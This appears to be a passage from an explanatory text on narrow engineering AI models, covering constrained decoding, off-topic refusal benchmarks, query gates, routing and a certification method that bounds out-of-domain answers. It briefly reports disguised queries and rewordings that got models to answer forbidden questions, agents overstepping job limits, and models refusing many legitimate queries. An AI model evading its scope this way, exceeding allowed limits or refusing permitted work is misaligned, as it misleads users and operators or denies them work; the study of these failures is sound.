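An equivalent test for Mini-Enedina could use the 50 mm shaft from the earlier example, with supports 500 mm apart. If its steel yields at 350 MPa and does not harden, the shaft collapses when the load in the middle reaches about 58 kN. For a load of 60 kN, the elastic formula would still give a deflection of 2.5 mm. The support forces would balance and the deflected shape would be symmetrical, so the answer would pass simple checks. The stress would reveal the mistake, but Bachelor-level problems don't include it.

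A narrow model may do badly on problems with no solution. Mini-Enedina's training data, for example, contained no problem that the model should have rejected. This is easier to correct in a narrow field, because a solver that can calculate the collapse load can generate thousands of shafts loaded beyond that limit, and the developer could train the model to reject them. Both the training and the test would also have to include solvable shafts just below the limit, or the model might learn to reject every heavy load.

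## What a fixed output format guarantees and what it costs

Software that receives an engineering answer must distinguish the load from the deflection. Developers therefore often ask language models for structured output, an answer in a fixed, machine-readable form such as named fields or a list of numbers. The most common form is JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. A schema lists the fields that must appear and the values each may take.

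A model can learn a format from its training data, as Mini-Enedina learned its channels. Constrained decoding instead enforces a format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. This lets other software read the output, but it doesn't make the numbers in the fields correct, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it makes them less accurate. Recent experiments suggest that asking for a format usually affects accuracy more than enforcing it does. For safety-critical work, the bigger concern is that enforcement can turn a visibly broken answer into one that looks usable.

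### How constrained decoding blocks tokens

Constrained decoding works as follows:

1. The developer writes the form as a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are acceptable.
2. Before each new token, software compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could come next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. The model's next token comes from this new distribution.

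Suppose a user asks for the force on a beam's support but forgets to give the position of the load. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a token that begins a refusal, 0.25 to "2" and 0.15 to "3". If the output field accepts only numbers, the software blocks the refusal. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.40, so "2" rises to 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and "3" to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. The model will answer 2 or 3, and the program that receives the number gets no indication that the model would probably have refused.

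The developer can fix this by adding a status field that accepts "solved" or "cannot solve", and by letting the number stay empty when the status is "cannot solve". If the model's preference carries over, "cannot solve" gets a probability of 0.60. Output is valid under both schemas, but only the new one lets the model report that it cannot solve the problem. The status should come before the number so that the model doesn't have to produce a number first. Even then, the model may label an impossible problem "solved", as it did with the mechanics problems.

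Software company BoundaryML's blog post *structured outputs create false confidence* illustrates the same problem using a schema for shop receipts. If somebody submits a picture of an elephant, the model needs a way to reply that the picture isn't a receipt.

Blocking tokens can also help. If the correct answer to the beam question were "2", the number-only field would have raised its probability from 25% to 62.5%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that with the prompt and the reasoning held fixed, blocking tokens can't make the correct answer less probable if the format permits that answer. The number-only field and the reactor-control model's list of six numbers both fail this condition when the correct response is to decline, because neither permits a refusal.

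The guarantee of a valid form also depends on the software. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six constrained-decoding programs on nearly 10,000 schemas from real applications. The best program supported twice as many schemas as the worst, and some programs accepted schemas but did not fully enforce them. An engineer should still validate the finished output with separate software.

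### The 2024 dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), on tracking objects as people swap them, and on Last Letter, which means joining the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.6% on the mathematics and 56.7% on Last Letter when it answered in free text. It scored 29.9% and 1.8% in JSON mode, which makes the output valid JSON.

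Field order explains much of the sharp drop in performance on Last Letter. Every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the answer before the reasoning, so the model generated its answer without first working through the problem. Format restrictions did less harm on tasks that involved choosing from a list, and sometimes helped. For example, they raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing among 49 medical diagnoses from 41.6% to 84.9%.

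Kurt rebutted Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*, published for .txt, a company that develops software for structured output. Kurt found that they had used different prompts for free text and JSON. One JSON prompt for Llama 3 8B instructed the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, the same model scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three tasks: 78% against 77% on the mathematics, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on the swapped objects. The gap on Last Letter is about six of 150 questions.

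The scoring method also made a large difference. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to find the final answer in each response. Kurt rescored one set of their recorded Last Letter responses and, for the same responses, got 35% with a strict text search, 57% with the language model and 61% with a more flexible search.

The rebuttal showed that the original comparison was unfair, but it came from a company that sells the technology and so is not neutral. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent re-examination, also reports major flaws in the 2024 study and describes the rebuttal as compelling, yet its title still partly supports Tam and colleagues' conclusion.

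### Asking for a format and enforcing it

To separate the effects, a tester has to compare three conditions: free text, a prompt that asks for the format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding switched on. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this for six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The table puts their averages beside results from the 2024 dispute, in which the prompts were not always matched:

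| Test | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, school mathematics (Tam and colleagues) | 94.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, Last Letter (Tam and colleagues) | 83.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, swapped objects (Tam and colleagues) | 82.9% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter (Kurt) | 66% | 73% | 77% |
| Six open models, average over four formats (Lee and colleagues) | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

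In every row, requesting the format changed accuracy more than enforcing it did. Requesting the format lowered accuracy in three rows and raised it in two, while enforcing the format raised accuracy in four.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to models reasoning and formatting at the same time. The structured response was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of cases, and models were most likely to go from a correct answer to an incorrect one when the format greatly changed the length of their response. Letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the result raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on average, but required two model calls.

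Other experiments favour letting the model reason before enforcing the format. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a grammar that permits only a final answer weakens reasoning, and reports gains of up to 10 percentage points from a grammar that also permits intermediate reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model write freely until it signals that it has finished, then enforces the format on the final answer. When the switch cut the reasoning short, performance on school mathematics fell by more than 30%.

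Some commercial models seem to have overcome the problem, at least for JSON. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforced JSON raised the average score of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.6 percentage points and that of Grok 4.1 Fast by 4.3. But GPT-5.4 nano, which also handled JSON well, lost 59 points on competition mathematics when it had to write in XML, another text format. It sometimes filled the answer field with text that was valid but not an answer, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". These are all small models, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

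The most recent test, by Nguyen and colleagues, includes the Qwen3.5 models from 2026. They distinguish enforcing a format from enforcing a rule about the answer, such as "exactly four letters" for the Last Letter task. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely first, enforcing JSON on its final answer left its score at 53.6%, but adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, already scored 93.9% and rose to 94.7% with JSON and 95.7% with the rule.

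Some of the much larger reported gains come from strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when software enforced the format, although its mathematical ability had not changed. Without enforcement, 99.8% of its responses were rejected because of their format, and even correct JSON counted as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers.

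Estimates of how constrained decoding affects speed conflict, and the choice of software matters more than the method itself. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower on school mathematics and less accurate than a carefully optimised prompt did. Geng and colleagues found that one program more than halved the time per token, because it skips generation where the grammar allows only one continuation, while two others at least roughly doubled it.

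### When valid answers hide failures

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how often a response has the right form but the wrong content. Ray gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks, first asking for JSON and then enforcing a schema with room only for the answer. These are the results per 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
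|---|---|---|
| Valid form, correct answer | 120 | 110 |
| Valid form, wrong answer | 495 | 889 |
| Invalid form | 385 | about 0 |

Enforcing the format left the number of usable correct answers almost unchanged and turned nearly all of the unreadable responses into wrong answers that software would accept. A wrong number in the right field goes on to the next step of an automatic process, which an unreadable response would at least have stopped.

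In another of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, with and without software enforcing the schema. All of the entries were valid in both cases, but the number with correct details fell from 183 without enforcement to 96 with it. Nearly all of the extra errors were wrong durations. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry.

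This result is hard to reconcile with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because a schema that already accepted every response should not have made the correct ones less likely. The decoding software may have enforced something narrower than the schema, such as one order of fields or one style of spacing, or the settings may have differed in some other way. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but reports that one of the three models in the main test also scored differently with another decoding program. The models tested were older and very small, so the loss may be larger or smaller in others. Operators still have good reason to test the exact combination of model, schema and software they plan to use.

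*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found larger benefits on 14 tasks such as reading receipts and filling in requests to other software. Enforcing the format made all the output from five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, valid in form. It also corrected prices that models had written as text instead of numbers, and raised the content score of a Llama model with a billion weights from 0.77 to 0.99. It couldn't add steps that a model had left out. When a task required a web search and then an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without enforcement. Another model requested both but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the text of the email, and it received full marks because the field was not empty.

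### What structure gives an engineer

The main benefit of structure is that ordinary software can check the answer. A field named "deflection_mm" specifies the unit, and checking the value against a plausible range can catch a number that the model gave in metres by mistake. If the response also contains a program, an engineer can run it again and compare the results. Fields for intermediate values, such as the support forces and the diameter used, show where a calculation went wrong. In the earlier shaft example, software could catch the changed diameter by comparing the recorded value with the one in the question. This works only if the calculation used the recorded value, which is easiest to ensure when the program reads it from the field.

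Checking the finished answer against a range is safer than enforcing the range during generation. Suppose a schema allows deflections of up to 1 mm, and the model is about to answer 3.2 mm for a shaft clamped at one end. A check afterwards would flag the 3.2. Constrained decoding would block the "3" and make the model write a smaller number, which would pass. Nguyen and colleagues gained accuracy from such rules because they knew that the correct answer always obeyed them, but an engineer looking for unsafe designs doesn't know whether the correct answer falls within the range.

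Passing these checks can mean three different things:

- *Valid form.* Every required field is present and contains the right kind of value. An answer of 2.06 mm for the earlier shaft has a valid form, although it is ten times too large.
- *Numerical validity.* The number agrees with a trusted solver's. This exposes the 2.06 mm, provided that the solver received the right dimensions and loads.
- *Physical validity.* The solver's equations describe the real part well enough for the decision at hand. With the supports only 150 mm apart, a solver that ignores shear gives 0.0055 mm, and a model could match it exactly. Including shear gives 0.0068 mm.

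Constrained decoding can guarantee that a model's output has a valid form, but not that its values are accurate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the two separately, as any test of an engineering model should. Checking whether the values are physically valid requires measurements or an engineer's judgement.

### Whether narrow models need it more

None of these experiments included a narrow model, so they give only indirect evidence. Chavan's results suggest that small general models need the most help producing valid output, since the largest of the five did so every time without enforcement. Many narrow models are small, but one trained on thousands of examples in a single format may gain little from enforcement. Mini-Enedina's responses already had a valid structure in every test. Constrained decoding wouldn't necessarily fix its unfinished fatigue analyses, because a grammar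 can't make a long solution fit within the model's token limit.

The checks work on any model's output. A schema for shafts is easy to write because the task is narrow, with nearly every problem involving the same dimensions, loads and units, but a general model can fill in the same fields.

When a question is outside the model's field, a fixed output format may do more harm with a narrow model than with a general one. A status field is of little use if the training data contained no example of "cannot solve", because the model will not have learned to give those words a noticeable probability. Enforcing the format would also remove the warning that users get from Mini-Enedina's gibberish. If software allowed the model to write only a number in a deflection field, it would answer a question about literature with a deflection value.

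## Keeping a model inside its field with instructions, gates and certificates

A status field lets a model decline a question, but something still has to decide which questions to refuse. A developer can give the model written instructions for deciding, put separate software in front of it, or check each answer against a second model trained only on the field. All three methods leave the model's other abilities in its weights.

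By 2025 the best commercial models were good at following instructions to stay within a field when the questions came from distant subjects. There is much less evidence about questions close to that field, which matter most in engineering.

### Accepting the right questions and refusing the rest

*OffTopicEval*, published in September 2025, tested 20 open-weight models and six commercial ones in 21 roles, such as a bank's help assistant and a medical scheduler. In each role the model received a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question. The prompt described the role, listed permitted and forbidden subjects and supplied a sentence for refusals. The researchers then sent three kinds of query:

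- *Legitimate queries.* GPT-5 wrote 50 for each role, and three people checked that they belonged there.
- *Plain off-topic queries.* These were 3,351 short examination questions on subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and law.
- *Disguised off-topic queries.* These were the same examination questions, reworded to resemble legitimate ones.

The score combines acceptance with refusal:

S = 2AR / (A + R)

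The score S is the harmonic mean of A, the share of legitimate queries that the model accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic queries. GPT-OSS 120B accepted 99.32% of legitimate queries and refused 80.42% of the plain off-topic queries and 35.82% of the disguised ones. Its R is therefore 58.12%, and its S is 2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / 157.44, or 73.33%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate than an ordinary average would be, so a model that accepted everything would score zero instead of 50%.

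| Model | Legitimate accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96% |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning version | 82.10% | 99.52% | 93.10% | 88.64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05% |
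| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45% |

Llama-3.3 70B answered nearly every legitimate query and nearly every disguised one. Mistral 24B refused about three quarters of the disguised queries, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. If an office sent 100,000 queries, 5% of them out-of-domain, Mistral would refuse about 25,500 legitimate queries at that rate, five times the total number of out-of-domain queries. The expected-harm formula assigns no harm to these refusals, but engineers would probably stop using the system.

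The score also weights disguised and plain queries equally, which suits a public chatbot that people try to trick. Engineers in a design office have little reason to disguise a question, so the refusal rate for plain queries is more relevant to them. On that measure, Qwen-3 235B does about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper names Mistral 24B as the best open model, but its results include the reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B at 88.64%. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models worse at refusing. That was true of five of the seven Qwen-3 sizes they tested with and without reasoning, but at the other two, 4B and 30B, the reasoning version scored 24 to 28 points higher. The paper lists a separate reasoning model only for those two sizes, so how a model was trained may matter more than whether it reasons.

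All six commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores for their successors are hard to find. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a way of strengthening the system prompt's influence while the model generates its answer. The nearest test of newer models is *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a job when crossing them would help finish it. Across eight models, the share of runs that stayed within the limits ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 35.6 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6, but the most capable models varied widely. The test covers limits on an agent's actions, so a good score wouldn't show that a model refuses questions outside its subject.

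### Reminders and other changes to the instructions

The researchers behind *OffTopicEval* also tried adding a reminder after each query. One version told the model to set the query aside, return to the system prompt and say yes or no to answering before it did anything else. It had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Legitimate accepted | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
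| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 53.9% → 95.0% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 65.1% → 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 89.0% → 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 79.9% → 71.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% | 63.9% → 51.2% |

After the reminder, Llama's score rose by 41 points, and it rejected almost no additional legitimate queries. Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite also refused far more disguised queries, but they rejected so many legitimate ones that their scores fell. The effect also varied by language. Mistral 24B's score rose by 8 points in English but fell by 48 in Hindi, where it accepted only 19% of legitimate queries.

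A gentler reminder, to restate the query in its shortest form before deciding, raised Llama's score by 23 points and Gemini Flash-Lite's by 4, but lowered Gemma's by 6. Both reminders make the model decide whether to answer before it starts answering. That may account for some of the gain, since Opus 5 also recognised impossible beams and disks much better when Yang and Wang asked only whether they were possible.

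Longer instructions helped up to a point. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic queries when given only the first paragraph of the system prompt. The rate rose to 85% with six paragraphs and fell to 71% with all eight. Going from one paragraph to eight raised Mistral's refusals of disguised queries from 7% to 77% but lowered its acceptance of legitimate ones from 91% to 72%.

The researchers also tried training the models to refuse off-topic queries, with poor results. They used LoRA on 2,000 examples from ten roles, half of them legitimate queries with answers and half off-topic queries with a fixed refusal. Afterwards, Qwen-3 4B refused only 3% of plain off-topic queries, down from 60%. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate on plain off-topic queries fell from 94% to 54%, though it refused more disguised ones. The researchers don't explain why refusals of plain queries fell. This was a single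 small experiment, but developers can't assume that adding refusals to a narrow model's training data will make it refuse off-topic queries.

One mistake can also lead to others in the same conversation. Acting as a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic queries, but only 53% of those that came after it had answered a disguised one. Software that judges each query without the earlier conversation would not have this weakness, although it might misjudge a follow-up such as "and for a thicker one?"

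### Near-domain queries

Examination questions on anatomy are so far from a bank's business that a model can refuse them by recognising the subject. Even a correct refusal therefore shows little about whether the model can detect the limits of its own competence. The disguised queries have the same weakness. They are worded like legitimate requests, but a human reader can easily see that the actual questions are just as far from banking.

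Near-domain queries are close to the field in content as well as wording. For example, a beam model might be asked about a steel plate 500 mm square and 10 mm thick under an even pressure of 20 kPa. It might treat the plate as a strip spanning 500 mm between two supports and report a deflection of 0.93 mm. If the plate rests on all four edges, it carries load in both directions and deflects only about 0.26 mm, so the beam answer is more than three times the true figure. If the plate rests only on its four corners, it deflects over 1.6 mm, and the beam answer is little more than half the true figure.

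This question differs from one that a beam model may answer by only a few words about the plate's shape and edges. By contrast, a bank assistant that answers an anatomy question breaks its instructions, but the answer may well be right, and nobody is likely to rely on it for a safety decision.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tests ways of detecting out-of-domain text under two conditions. In the "far" condition, the out-of-domain text comes from different collections than the in-domain text. In the "near" condition, it comes from the same collection and differs only in topic. The paper reports that near text was substantially harder to detect. This result probably understates the problem for engineering, since two topics in one collection can still have quite different vocabularies.

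Mini-Enedina's published test used questions far outside its field, so its incoherent answers don't show how it would respond to a plate problem. A more useful test would pair each beam problem with one about a plate, a curved bar or a beam of nonlinear material, with the same dimensions and loads. The tester would then report how many beam problems the model accepts and how many of the paired problems it refuses, separately from its results on trivia. Yang and Wang paired solvable problems with impossible ones on the same principle.

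### Gates in front of a model

A gate is separate software that decides whether a query may reach the model, or whether an answer may reach the user. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a gated assistant that answers questions from scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Before searching its documents, the assistant uses a short call to a language model to classify each message as on-topic or off-topic, which removes sales pitches, job applications and spam. Genuine scientific questions that the documents don't cover usually pass this gate, so the assistant is also set up to tell users when its documents hold no answer and refer them to a person.

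*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a system with a numerical gate. Like the nuclear document tool, the system turns the query and the retrieved passages into lists of numbers. It then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The system rejects the query if the average similarity across the retrieved passages is below 0.3. After the model writes its answer, the system runs a second check with a threshold of 0.5.

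A gate that averages similarity scores can reject a good question. If one passage answers the query exactly and scores 0.8, while three others score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 0.29 and the user gets no answer. Accepting a question outside the model's field is more dangerous. A question about plates would match passages about beam supports and deflections quite well, because similarity measures shared subject matter, not whether the passages' method applies.

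Comparisons of gates show that the choice of software matters a great deal. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tested three on CLINC150, a public collection of everyday requests to a digital assistant, some of which fall outside its listed functions:

| Gate | Out-of-scope requests caught (recall) | F1 | Share of its rejections that were right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, a general model | 85.6% | 85.0% | 84% |
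| RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 73.0% | 98% |
| TF-IDF, a classifier based on word counts | 36.4% | 51.7% | 89% |

Precision is the share of rejections that were right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the last column can be calculated from the other two. Claude caught many more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, and the paper concludes that it is far better at declining them. But about one in six of Claude's rejections was wrong, compared with one in fifty for RoBERTa. The share of rejections that are wrong would be higher in an office where out-of-scope requests are rarer than in the test. Which gate is better depends on whether missing an out-of-scope request does more harm than rejecting a valid one.

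A developer can combine the two kinds. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a small classifier handles the requests it can classify confidently and passes the rest to a language model, which picks one of the most likely categories or declares the request out of scope. The researchers trained the language model for this step on ordinary in-scope requests, offering it only wrong categories so that "out of scope" became the right answer. A developer working in a narrow field therefore doesn't have to imagine every question from outside it. But the language model receives only the requests the classifier cannot classify confidently, so it would never check a plate question that the classifier confidently labelled "beam deflection".

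### Routing between models

Leitão Filho and colleagues propose putting a general model in front of a set of narrow ones as a router, which sends each query to the model meant to handle it. The general model would answer broad questions itself and pass specialised ones to the narrow models, to give users both breadth and depth.

Such a system can be less accurate than its best part. Suppose the router sends 97% of queries to the right model, and that model answers 99% of them correctly. If every misrouted query counts as an error, the overall accuracy is

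0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603

or about 96%. Out of 1,000 queries, 30 go to the wrong place and about 10 of the other 970 get a wrong answer. Three quarters of the errors therefore come from the router. Perfecting the narrow model would raise the total only to 97%, while cutting the router's errors from 3% to 1% would raise it to 98%.

Counting every misrouted query as an error is sometimes too harsh. If all 30 were beam questions that the router sent to the general model, and it answered 27 of them correctly, overall accuracy would be about 98.7%. If they were plate questions sent to the beam model, it would probably answer most of them wrongly, in its usual format. If the beam model had a working refusal, it would refuse them instead, which would waste time but mislead nobody. A developer needs to know which way the router errs as well as how often.

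Adding a new narrow model can also break the router. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the categories of one application and 0% on those of another, because it could output only the labels it was trained on. A general model given each application's list of categories scored about 94% on both without retraining.

The router has to apply a good deal of mechanics to tell a beam from a plate, a curved bar or a beam loaded past collapse, and a general model that can do this may not need a narrow model to solve the problem. In Yang and Wang's tests, several general models solved all 38 solvable beam and disk problems themselves. A general model that answers 98% of an office's questions correctly would do better alone than as the router in the 96% system, though it might cost more to run.

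### Certifying that an answer is unlikely

Tests of instructions and gates only show how they handled particular queries, so they can't rule out that somebody will find a wording that gets through. *OffTopicEval* reports that a further change of wording got GPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer a forbidden programming question. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) looks for a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Its method, VALID, checks the answer instead of the question.

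It uses two models. A large general model writes the answer, and a small guide model, trained on text from the chosen field, checks it. The steps are:

1. The large model receives the prompt x and writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the probability that the large model gives to exactly this answer after this prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens.
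3. It calculates G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same answer. The guide doesn't see the prompt.
4. It accepts the answer if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
5. If the answer fails, the large model tries again, up to T times in all. If every attempt fails, the system abstains.

The threshold grows with N because the gap between the models adds up over the tokens. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the large model assigns each token a probability of 0.1. For an in-domain answer, the guide assigns each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. For an out-of-domain answer, the guide assigns 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is about 3.3. A threshold of k = 2 per token would accept the first answer and reject the second, whatever their length.

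The guarantee follows from step 4. An answer that passes must satisfy

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

On one attempt, the chance that the system returns y is L(y|x) if y passes and zero if it doesn't. In both cases it is no more than 2^(kN) · G(y). With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as large. If M(y|x) is the probability that the complete system returns y, then for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

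The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of words by the user can raise the limit.

For the out-of-domain answer in the example, with ten tokens, k = 2 and one attempt, the limit is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A prompt that makes the large model likely to write this answer also raises L(y|x), so the answer fails the check. To pass, the answer can have an average probability per token of at most 0.04 under the large model, which makes the chance of writing all ten tokens at most 0.04¹⁰, again about 10⁻¹⁴. For the in-domain answer, the limit is about 10⁻⁷, well above the 10⁻¹⁰ that the large model gives it, so the answer passes.

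### Results in three fields

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer news and medical questions. They trained a separate guide network from scratch on text from each field. The guides had 33.7, 109.3 and 184 million weights, respectively. The large model was Gemma 2, with two billion weights, for the first two fields and Llama 3 8B for medicine. The out-of-domain text included film reviews, an old Bible, posts on other subjects from the same collection as the computer news and, for medicine, general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography.

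With the threshold set so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain text, 95% of the out-of-domain samples in all three fields had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. In medicine, the median limit was about 24 orders of magnitude below the large model's probability of giving the same answer after an ordinary prompt. A looser threshold separated the two groups best, rejecting 99% of the out-of-domain answers and 1% of the medical ones, but it made the limits less strict.

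A developer would more likely start from the limit, so Emde and colleagues take the highest limit among the out-of-domain answers on a list, call it ε and choose the threshold to match. To keep ε at 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt, the system had to reject 15% of the genuine medical answers. They also measured the effect on Llama's results on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on medical research papers. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the full reference answer passed the check.

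| Limit on each listed out-of-domain answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The stricter limit rejected about a third of the correct answers. Allowing more attempts recovers some of them, because the large model may word its next answer in a way that passes. The drawback is small, since ten attempts raise the limit only tenfold.

### What the certificate covers

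A certificate limits the probability of each out-of-domain answer on a list, but not their combined probability. Emde and colleagues describe a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year from a given set, and suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is low enough for a single answer, since the service handles about 315 million requests a year. But if the set contained 10,000 answers, each at the limit, their combined probability could reach 10⁻⁵, or about 3,000 responses a year. The real number could be far lower, but the certificate alone doesn't rule out this worst case.

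The list can't be complete either. Suppose a harmful answer has ten places where any of five words would fit. It then has nearly ten million versions, and if the probability of each is limited to 10⁻¹⁰, the limit for all of them together is about one in a thousand. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits over every unwanted answer, so they use a finite sample.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that an in-domain answer is true. The guide scores how typical text is of its field, and Emde and colleagues expect that it usually can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Llama got more than a quarter of the PubMedQA questions wrong before any filtering, and the check isn't designed to find those mistakes.

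The guide is also weak on near-domain queries, because it never sees the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant. "Once a year" is a good answer when the user asks how often to file a tax return and a terrible one when the user asks how often to shower, but the guide would score it the same both times. Likewise, it would score "the maximum deflection is 0.93 mm" as typical text about beams, even if the question was about a plate.

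They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject in its answer. This helps only if the unusual words raise the ratio of the large model's probability to the guide's by enough. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens contains the word "plate" once, and the guide gives that word a probability of one in a million while the large model gives it a probability close to one. The word adds about 20 to the logarithm of the ratio, or 0.2 per token. If the two models give the other tokens the same probabilities, the average is still far below the 1 per token of the in-domain answer in the earlier example, so the plate answer passes.

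The method also needs the probability that the large model assigns to each token. An operator running an open model can calculate these probabilities, but one using a commercial service depends on the provider to supply them.

Even so, the method suggests that a narrow model like Mini-Enedina might be more useful for checking a general model's shaft calculations than for producing them. The medical guide could recognise text from other fields even though it was much worse at answering questions than the system it guarded, and the Shakespeare guide was slightly smaller than Mini-Enedina. Mini-Enedina would first need further training on the general model's writing, as the medical guide did, or it would reject correct solutions because of their style. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a trial should include solutions to plate problems among the answers the guide has to reject.

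## Removing a model's other abilities

Instructions, gates and certificates control which answers reach the user, but the general model can still write about any subject. A developer who wants a model without abilities outside its domain has to remove them or prevent them from forming. Researchers have had some success in removing single subjects, such as biology, but nobody appears to have reduced a general model to one branch of engineering and shown that its other abilities were gone.

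Michaud and colleagues identify two obstacles to building narrow models. A network may learn some skills only after simpler ones, so a narrow training set can fail to teach the skill the developer wants. Networks also spread skills over shared components, so removing one skill can damage another.

### Skills that build on other skills

In the parity experiment described earlier, networks learned to tell whether 16 bits held an odd or even number of ones only if they also trained on easier four-bit tasks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network works out the parity of each group of four bits and then combines the four results, so it never has to handle all 16 bits at once.

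Networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can do this in two stages, and 27 of 40 succeeded, compared with 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer. Widening the single layer until both kinds of network had about the same number of weights didn't help, since only 16 of 40 then succeeded. But the explanation is incomplete, because the easier tasks also sped up learning in networks with one hidden layer.

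A narrow training set can avoid this obstacle if it includes the simpler skills. Mini-Enedina's set does to some extent, since its Bachelor problems teach the bending moments that the harder problems require.

### Skills that share neurons

To study the second obstacle, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of parity tasks. Each family had three easy tasks, each on three bits, and one hard task on all nine. They then tried to keep one hard task and remove the other by pruning the neurons whose deletion least changed the network's loss on the task they were keeping. Loss measures how badly a network predicts, and for a language model it is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

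Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted task, though a little further training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. In many networks, this training could also partly restore the unwanted task. Some neurons mattered to both tasks, so pruning could not separate them cleanly. In other networks, which differed only in width or random starting weights, pruning removed the unwanted task completely. Because the same procedure can succeed on one network and fail on another, a developer would have to check every finished network.

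Michaud and colleagues got better results by first training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on its weights. This training minimised

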